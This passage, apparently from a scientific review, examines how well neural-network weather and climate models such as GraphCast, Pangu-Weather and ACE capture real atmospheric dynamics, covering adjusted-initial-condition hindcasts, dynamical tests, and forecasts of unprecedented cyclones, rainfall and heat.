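The model is the same rule without the pushes, $y_{n+1}=2y_n \pmod 1$. If each push is 0.001 up or down, decided by a coin toss, a forecast from the exact starting value fails after about ten steps, because the effect of the first push has doubled each time. But someone who learns all the pushes afterwards can start the model from

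$$y_0=x_0+\frac{\xi_0}{2}+\frac{\xi_1}{4}+\frac{\xi_2}{8}+\dots$$

This changes the initial condition by at most 0.001, and the model then stays within 0.001 of the system at every step, however long the record. It stays this close because the adjusted initial condition contains the results of all the future coin tosses.

The same formula shows how an adjusted start can hide model error. Suppose that instead of random pushes, the real system adds 0.001 at every step, but the model leaves this out. The formula then gives a start that is wrong by 0.001 but produces a far better forecast than the true start does.

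Mathematicians have proved a shadowing lemma for chaotic systems in which small differences clearly either grow or shrink in every direction. In these systems, if each step of a path nearly follows the system's rule, some exact solution stays close to the whole path. Hakim and colleagues cite a computed solution of Lorenz's 1963 equations that an exact solution shadows for 850,000 time units. Shadowing is not guaranteed to last that long in a weather model. Orrell and colleagues found that model error limits how closely any run can shadow the real weather, so a small change to the starting state can compensate for that error only for a limited time.

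Hakim and colleagues suggest that the adjusted GraphCast forecasts shadow ERA5 imperfectly and that model error makes them drift away from it. Consistent with this, squared error in the adjusted forecasts doubled only every 5.8 days, whereas two GraphCast runs from slightly different states diverge with a doubling time of about a day. The slow growth depended largely on fitting the initial conditions to the later weather. When the search fitted only the first 14 days, errors afterwards grew as fast as in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage had disappeared by about day 30.

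### Whether the hindcasts contradict the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that. They think the large scales are probably predictable for at least 30 days and only weakly affected by the small scales. On this view, GraphCast's lack of fast small-scale error growth isn't necessarily a fault.

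Their experiment has one advantage over twin experiments, because its target is a record of real weather rather than another run of the same model. But the argument still fails for the reason shown by the coin-toss example. Thunderstorms could shift the large-scale winds unpredictably, and a starting state chosen afterwards could still allow for those shifts. The hindcasts are therefore compatible with a limit of two weeks as well as one of 30 days. GraphCast also can't represent thunderstorms, because the version used here has grid points one degree apart, or about 110 km at the equator. Vonich and Hakim restrict their findings to large weather systems.

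They also define the limit of predictability differently from Lorenz. Their limit is the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. Lorenz's is the time two almost identical states take to become unrelated. In the coin-toss system, Lorenz's limit is about ten steps, while theirs is infinite.

The method cannot be used for real forecasts, because it needs the future weather as an input. Measuring the starting state accurately enough would also be hopeless at this range. Even if differences in GraphCast doubled only every two days, they would grow about 33,000-fold in 30 days. To keep the error in the 500-hectopascal height within 50 metres on day 30, the growing part of the starting error would have to be below 1.5 millimetres, whereas present analyses are uncertain by metres.

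Tobias Selz told Voosen that there was no evidence the adjusted states were closer to the real atmosphere, and that they might simply suit GraphCast. Selz also suspected that any disturbance would eliminate the gain in forecast range. Peter Dueben of ECMWF was more sympathetic and had long doubted that the butterfly effect matters much for weather forecasts. James Doyle of the US Naval Research Laboratory accepted that small errors spread, but thought it was an open question how much they matter.

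### Steering towards weather that never happened

The same kind of search can lead a model to an outcome that never occurred. Hurricane Fiona travelled north to Nova Scotia in September 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for a small change to the weather two days earlier that would have made Fiona hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used a coarse version of NeuralGCM, and their target was very low pressure near where Sandy made landfall.

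After 1,000 adjustments, the simulated storm turned sharply west and deepened to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unadjusted forecast and about 940 for the real Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially an upstream trough of low pressure, rather than to the hurricane. Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random changes of comparable size, and none produced anything like this storm. They warn that their result doesn't show how probable such a storm is.

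Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, used a similar search to make the 2021 heatwave up to 3.7 °C hotter than in any of 75 ensemble members. So reaching the target doesn't show that a search has found the real starting state. A hotter heatwave is a much easier target than four weeks of global weather, though. A starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as a 32-day record, so Vonich and Hakim couldn't have fitted an arbitrary sequence of maps.

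They also considered whether their adjustments resemble adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to a photograph that make a network mislabel it. They think this unlikely, partly because their search reduces the network's error, whereas such attacks are meant to increase it. This argument is weak because an attacker who wants a cat labelled as a dog also reduces an error, the distance from the label "dog". The average adjustment makes physical sense, which is better evidence, but it accounts for very little of the improvement.

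### Changing the model instead of the starting state

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried the opposite experiment. They kept the ERA5 starting state and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. To limit the number of adjustable values, they used low-rank adaptation, a method developed for language models. It leaves each table of weights $W$ in place and adds the product of two thin tables:

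$$W'=W+c\,BA$$

where $c$ is a fixed scaling factor. A table with 1,000 rows and 500 columns has 500,000 entries, but if $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, the search has only 1,500 numbers to adjust.

Changing one table in this way, with 1,536 adjustable numbers, cut the squared error at day ten by 71%. Changing 64 tables, with about 90,000 numbers, cut it by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state did for the same dates. Once the outcome is known, a search can evidently remove most of the error in a ten-day forecast by adjusting very few numbers. The small size of the starting states relative to the record therefore protects less against overfitting than it seemed to.

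They then adjusted the starting state and the weights together, with a penalty that favoured one or the other. For every penalty they tried, the root-mean-square error of the 500-hectopascal height fell by between 74% and 80%. A good fit therefore can't show how much of the original error came from the starting state and how much from the model.

Forecasters had met this problem in the 1990s, when they searched for "key analysis errors", the changes to a starting state that would most reduce the error of a 48-hour forecast. Vonich and Hakim recount that different ways of measuring the error led to very different changes, which had similar benefits. The changes also often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse, which is hard to explain if they were true corrections.

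To separate the two kinds of error, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state at each step of the search only if it improved the ten-day forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If a change improved only GraphCast's forecast, they rejected it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in the root-mean-square error of the 500-hectopascal height over days 1 to 10.

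| Forecast | Without referee | With referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, adjusted starting state only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same starting state | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, adjusted starting state and weights | – | 75% |

The referee narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percentage points to 10 (the rounded figures differ slightly). GraphCast's overall improvement shrank only a little, because the changed weights replaced most of the improvement that the starting state no longer provided. These results suggest that much of the improvement from the original adjustments came from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

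The remaining 31% may not be a true correction to the starting state. Pangu was used to check each change against the known outcome, so its own improvement isn't an independent test. Both networks were also trained on ERA5, so the check could miss any fault they share. On half of the dates, Pangu did better without the check if the search stopped at the best moment, so some of the benefit comes from not searching for too long. The changed weights don't improve GraphCast in general either, since they made the day 5 forecast 9% worse with the original starting state.

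In a last experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted a different set of weight changes for each day of the forecast. This cut the squared error over ten days by 87%, compared with 79% for adjusting only the starting state, but the extra freedom also made overfitting more likely. They ask, "Where does meaningful shadowing end and overfitting begin?" and write that the result makes their earlier interpretation of 30-day shadowing as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit less certain.

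They recommend checking the adjusted starting states against independent observations and testing them in more models. A state closer to the real atmosphere should agree better with measurements that ERA5 didn't use. It should also improve forecasts from a physics-based model, a test Vonich and Hakim have suggested.

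## Tests of learned physics and of weather outside the training record

Researchers can test what a network has learned about physics by adding a disturbance whose effects theory predicts and checking the network's response. Adjusting the starting weather until a forecast is accurate reveals little, because errors in the starting state and the network can cancel. Researchers have also tested networks on storms, heatwaves and climates more extreme than any in the training data. The results suggest that the networks have learned some real dynamics, mostly about how large weather systems move and develop, and can apply them in regions where they had no direct example. What they have learned is patchy at small scales and less reliable beyond the range of the training data.

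### Four disturbances with known effects

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, set Pangu-Weather four textbook problems. They began from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day's map. The network would normally start to change this average at once, so they cancelled that change at every step:

$$x(t+1)=N(x(t))-\big[N(\bar x)-\bar x\big]+f$$

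Here $N$ is the network, $\bar x$ is the seasonal average and $f$ is a steady heating used in only one test. Without a disturbance, the weather stays at $\bar x$ forever, so whatever develops comes from the disturbance. In the real atmosphere, a local disturbance spreads at a limited speed. Hakim and Masanam expected a disturbance in Pangu to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in its training prevented this, but in all four tests the effects spread outward from the source.

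In the hardest test of Pangu, researchers lowered the 500-hectopascal surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the wind and temperature unchanged. Theory predicts that air will start flowing into the low, and that the Earth's rotation will then turn it until it blows along the lines of equal height. After one hour, Pangu produced a wind of 5 metres per second towards the low. After three hours the wind had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six it blew nearly along the lines of equal height. The low had meanwhile filled from a depth of 100 metres to 58. At the equator, where the Earth's rotation has little effect on the wind, the air flowed straight towards the centre. No day in ERA5 contains a large low with no wind around it, so the network can't have copied this sequence from its training data.

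The heating test warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. Over 20 days, a train of waves spread into the middle latitudes of both hemispheres and was stronger in the winter hemisphere, as theory predicts. In another test, a trough near Japan produced a surface storm to its east within two days, and by day 4 a chain of highs and lows had reached North America. The same trough produced much weaker storms in summer.

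In the last test, Hakim and Masanam placed weak lows in the tropical Atlantic. Those shallower than about 5 hectopascals didn't intensify, while deeper ones quickly became hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour, a low that had grown rapidly in moist air decayed. Pangu doesn't calculate the heat released by condensation, so it must have learned from the data that these storms need moisture.

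These are good reasons to reject the idea that Pangu only matches whole weather maps. But Hakim and Masanam compared its responses with theory mainly by shape and timing, and didn't run the same tests in a physics-based model, so a response with the right pattern but the wrong strength could have passed.

### Weak vertical motion and unbalanced winds

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, did measure strength, and found that Pangu's air rises and sinks too weakly. Vertical motion depends on the divergent wind, because air that flows together or spreads apart has to move up or down to conserve mass:

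$$\omega(p)=\omega(p_s)-\int_{p_s}^{p}\nabla\!\cdot\!\mathbf u\;dp$$

Here $\omega$ is the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel changes, $p_s$ is the surface pressure, and $\nabla\cdot\mathbf u$ is the rate at which the horizontal wind spreads apart. If the air converges at a rate of 0.00001 per second throughout the lower half of the atmosphere, it rises at about 7 centimetres per second at the top of that layer. This ascent is slow compared with the horizontal wind, but it produces much of the cloud and rain in large storms.

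A forecast that reproduces the atmosphere's mechanism should keep the divergent wind in proportion to the rest of the wind. ECMWF's physics-based model did, but in Pangu the divergent wind weakened as the forecast went on. Over the oceans, vertical motion in Pangu was about 40% weaker than in a physics-based hindcast at the same nominal resolution. That comparison covers only a few days in September 2023, but Bonavita found a related fault in six months of forecasts, which had too little energy at wavelengths below about 500 to 700 km. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu forecast a central pressure of 986 hectopascals for Typhoon Doksuri, while ECMWF's model forecast 957. The actual pressure was 944.

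Training a model to minimize average error blurs its forecasts, which explains some of this. But Pangu lost fine detail within the first day, when the mean of ECMWF's ensemble still had about as much as ERA5. If Pangu were only averaging over possible outcomes, its forecasts should have resembled that mean, so uncertainty in the initial conditions can't be the whole explanation.

*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) found the opposite fault in a network with sharper output, whose grid is finer over one region. For the windstorm Poly, the network's departures from geostrophic balance between wind and pressure were unrealistically large. Smoothing the output brought it closer to balance, which suggests that much of the imbalance was noise. This test is very sensitive to noise on a fine grid, because a one-metre error in the height difference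 between two points 10 km apart changes the calculated balanced wind by about 10 metres per second.

The variables in a network's forecast can also be less consistent with one another than those in a physics-based forecast. If a physics-based model makes a storm too deep, for example, its equations usually make the winds too strong as well. In *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models*, Afargan-Gerstman, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the North Atlantic storms of February 2020 and found that errors in physically linked variables were less strongly correlated in the networks' forecasts than in the physics-based ones.

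### Tracing a forecast back through the network

Researchers have also compared which features of the starting weather the two kinds of model rely on when they forecast the same storm. They choose a number $J$ that describes the storm and calculate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0}$$

for every starting value $x_0$. A large result at some place means that a small change there would alter the storm considerably. For a physics-based model, this requires a special program called an adjoint. For a network, researchers can use the calculation with which Vonich and Hakim adjusted their starting states.

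In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared the network's map of sensitive places with the adjoint's for a 36-hour forecast of the cyclone Xynthia. The two maps had very similar structures, and changing the starting weather according to either map had similar effects on the storm. This similarity is better evidence that the network learned the relevant dynamics than an accurate forecast would be, though it comes from one storm at short range.

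Beucler and colleagues describe a similar calculation for a network's forecast of the 2022 Pakistan floods, made several weeks ahead. The rainfall forecast depended on sea surface temperatures in the central tropical Pacific and western Indian Ocean, which meteorologists already regarded as causes of the floods.

Some of the dependences that AI weather models learn make no physical sense. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) mapped the inputs that affected GraphCast's and AIFS's six-hour forecasts of rain near Dubai. Sound travels about 6,500 km in six hours, so weather further away shouldn't matter. GraphCast relied mainly on nearby weather, but its forecast also depended on points all over the globe, arranged like the mesh on which the network passes information. AIFS depended on a band of latitude that matched its internal design.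 The maps show only relative sensitivity, so they don't show how much these distant points changed the forecast rain.

They also suggest that a network may represent similar storms from different regions in similar ways, which would help it apply what it learned in one place to another. They call this speculation and leave testing it to future work. Such work is difficult because, as Stanley (2025) points out in the *Eos* article *Unveiling what's under the hood in AI weather models*, a network's millions of weights don't correspond to separate physical processes. Stanley describes an algorithm that avoids this problem by searching weather data directly for equations. It recovered known equations from a global record, so the record contains enough information to identify some of the physics. But the record came from data assimilation, so some of that information may have come from the equations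 of a physics-based model.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed storms from a network's training data to test it outside the range it was fitted to. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. They trained FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5, five times each from different random initial weights, and tested the 25 networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Category 5 here means a central pressure below 970 hectopascals in ERA5, which underestimates the strength of the most intense storms.

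| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms intensified, though somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, but no strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
| Every map with a tropical cyclone below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3 to 5), also a quarter of the data | Storms barely deepened past 980 hPa |
| Only the maps with such cyclones in the western Pacific | Many western Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
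| Only the maps with such cyclones in the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

The random removal shows that having less data wasn't the cause. When a forecast started from a cyclone that was already very strong, the network trained without strong cyclones weakened it towards the intensities in its training data. A few of its thousands of forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the network was becoming unstable. It scored about as well as the fully trained network on ordinary weather and cyclone tracks, so the usual tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

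The network's training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. These didn't help, probably because they get their energy from temperature contrasts rather than condensation, and their winds relate differently to pressure. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help, although not enough to match full training. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones, the network trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the fully trained one. Some of what it had learned about cyclones in one ocean therefore applied in another.

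Sun and colleagues also checked the balance of forces in the cyclones. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the wind $V$ above the surface layer should approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

where $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. With a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre, the curvature term $V^2/r$ is about 20 times larger than the rotation term $fV$, so a rule learned from ordinary large storms would be badly wrong here. ERA5's cyclones satisfy the equation. Neither the fully trained network nor the one without strong cyclones did so within about 200 km of the centre, and full training made no clear difference. The fully trained network was much better at forecasting intensity because it had examples of strong cyclones, not because it kept this balance.

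Learned models can predict a storm's rare behaviour poorly even when its intensity is familiar from the training record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but not rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Dubai's rain in April 2024

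In April 2024, ERA5 recorded 60 mm of rain in 12 hours around Dubai, averaged over an area 100 km across. The highest such total for that area in the training data of GraphCast and AIFS was 33 mm, yet both networks forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, with the right timing. In their Dubai study, Sun and colleagues considered two explanations. The networks could have extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai, or they could have learned from storms elsewhere that were at least as wet, which the study calls translocation. The training data contained such storms, and like Dubai's, they were driven by a low-pressure system drawing in moist air.

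To decide between the explanations, they briefly retrained GraphCast on data that kept Dubai's record unchanged but capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm per 12 hours. GraphCast's rain forecast for the 2024 storm fell to just above 30 mm, while its forecast of the winds and pressures stayed accurate. The cap should have made little difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weather.

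This is strong evidence that GraphCast uses much the same rule for rain in different places, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate. The altered data contained false examples in which powerful storms produced only 30 mm, and these could have taught the network to limit the rain everywhere. Training a new network on data that simply leaves out the very wet storms would be a cleaner test, but it would take far more computing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some extrapolation remains possible.

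GraphCast also underpredicted extreme rain within its training range. For five storms that produced 90 mm or more in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Blurring probably explains part of this. Another network, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, when there was less blurring. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm well, so the event doesn't show that either kind of model is better.

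### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The Dubai forecasts were a success on one unprecedented event. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at records all over the world. They took every place and time in 2018 and 2020 at which temperature or wind went beyond anything in the training period. For 2020 alone, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, according to Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. (One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring places, so the number of independent events is much smaller.)

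The neural networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based model over all weather, but ECMWF's model beat them on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The networks underestimated how extreme these events were, and their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the record.

Choosing cases by their outcome can distort such a comparison. A forecaster who predicted 45 °C every day would look excellent on the days when it reached 45 °C. But the networks also forecast too few records, which this kind of selection can't explain.

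In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, networks predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. However, the networks didn't reproduce the sharp temperature change at the front. The meteorologists who studied the case suspect that the networks had learned the typical speed of such fronts, which happened to be closer to this front's actual speed than the physics-based forecasts were. If so, a network could get the timing right without representing what made this front unusual.

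Newer networks have closed part of the gap, most clearly for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent ensemble networks on 178 cyclones. The operational networks' lead over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. Google DeepMind's cyclone model beat a specialised regional model on intensity in 2025, even though its input was coarser than the grid of a global physics-based model, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. It can't calculate the storm's core in detail, so it must estimate intensity from larger-scale conditions and the behaviour of past storms.

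Those results don't establish that the newer networks can extrapolate, because their training data contain many strong cyclones. Messori and colleagues found that almost all tests on record-breaking weather used older networks, which give a single forecast and tend to produce blurred maps. Results for ensemble networks are promising, but many come from the networks' developers, and none cover record-breaking weather systematically. For the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, an ensemble network gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble, but the average forecast from each was too cool in the northeast. It is therefore unclear whether newer networks still trail on record-breaking weather.

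### A warmer climate

A climate model has to go further outside the record, because nobody has observed the atmosphere with twice today's carbon dioxide. AIMIP compares AI models run as climate models and tests how well they respond to changed conditions. In its first phase, the models simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea surface temperatures. Beucler and colleagues report that several reproduced the main features of the climate and its response to El Niño, but some warmed too little. When modellers changed the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere, the models' responses diverged, so they can't all be right. Matching the past few decades evidently doesn't determine how a network will respond to new conditions.

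ACE is a network that emulates physics-based climate models. One version, ACE2-SOM, was trained on simulations with today's carbon dioxide level, twice that level and four times that level. It then reproduced a simulation with three times today's level, including the heaviest rain. Sidik (2025), in the *Eos* article *A step toward AI modeling of the whole Earth system*, notes that land also warmed more than the ocean in ACE2-SOM's results, as expected.

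The network failed when modellers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. The ocean, represented by a simple physical model, warmed at a reasonable pace, but the atmosphere reached its final climate within about 90 days, which violates conservation of energy. In the training simulations, high carbon dioxide had always occurred with an already warm sea, so the network could not separate their effects. Aurora and AIFS made a similar error by treating the date as a cause of summer temperatures.

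The developers largely fixed the problem by adding simulations in which carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature varied independently. The new version did better on combinations it hadn't trained on, even though it used about 25% fewer examples than either earlier version. So at least some failures outside the record come from causes that always changed together in the training data. But the missing combinations had to come from a physics-based model, so that model's accuracy limits the network's accuracy on them.

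### Which parts to leave to equations

Developers of hybrid models conclude that a climate model should keep the known equations for large-scale air motion and radiation, and learn only what those equations leave out. NeuralGCM does this for air motion, and the Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA) applies the idea to the whole climate system. According to Beucler and colleagues, CliMA argues that conservation of mass and energy will still hold in a climate nobody has observed, whereas a fitted relation may not. Clouds respond both to warming and directly to carbon dioxide, and temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together throughout the record. A model that calculates radiation from physical laws can separate their effects on clouds without data in which they changed independently.

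CliMA uses a fitted model for snow because the snow conditions of a warmer world probably already occur somewhere in today's range of latitudes and altitudes. This approach relies on applying what a model learned in one place to another, which also helped FourCastNet and GraphCast.

Keeping physical equations in a hybrid model doesn't guarantee that it will respond correctly. Physics-based climate models still disagree about how much the Earth will warm, largely because of clouds, which hybrids also have to approximate. NeuralGCM, which keeps the equations of motion, still lacked a realistic butterfly effect. Sun and colleagues note in their cyclone study that hybrids contain nothing designed to compensate for a shortage of extreme examples, so their ability to forecast unprecedented storms also needs testing.

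For forecasts a few days ahead, some of the most successful combinations reverse this division, with the learned model predicting the large-scale weather and the physics-based model adding the finer detail. Canadian researchers improved the skill of their physics-based model by steering its large-scale winds towards GraphCast's forecast. In another case reported by Messori and colleagues, a regional physics-based model received its surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather instead of the US global model. This extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain in the July 2023 North China floods from 3 days ahead to 8.5. Decades of records contain many examples of how large weather systems move over a week, but few of such extreme local rain and none of a world with much more carbon dioxide.
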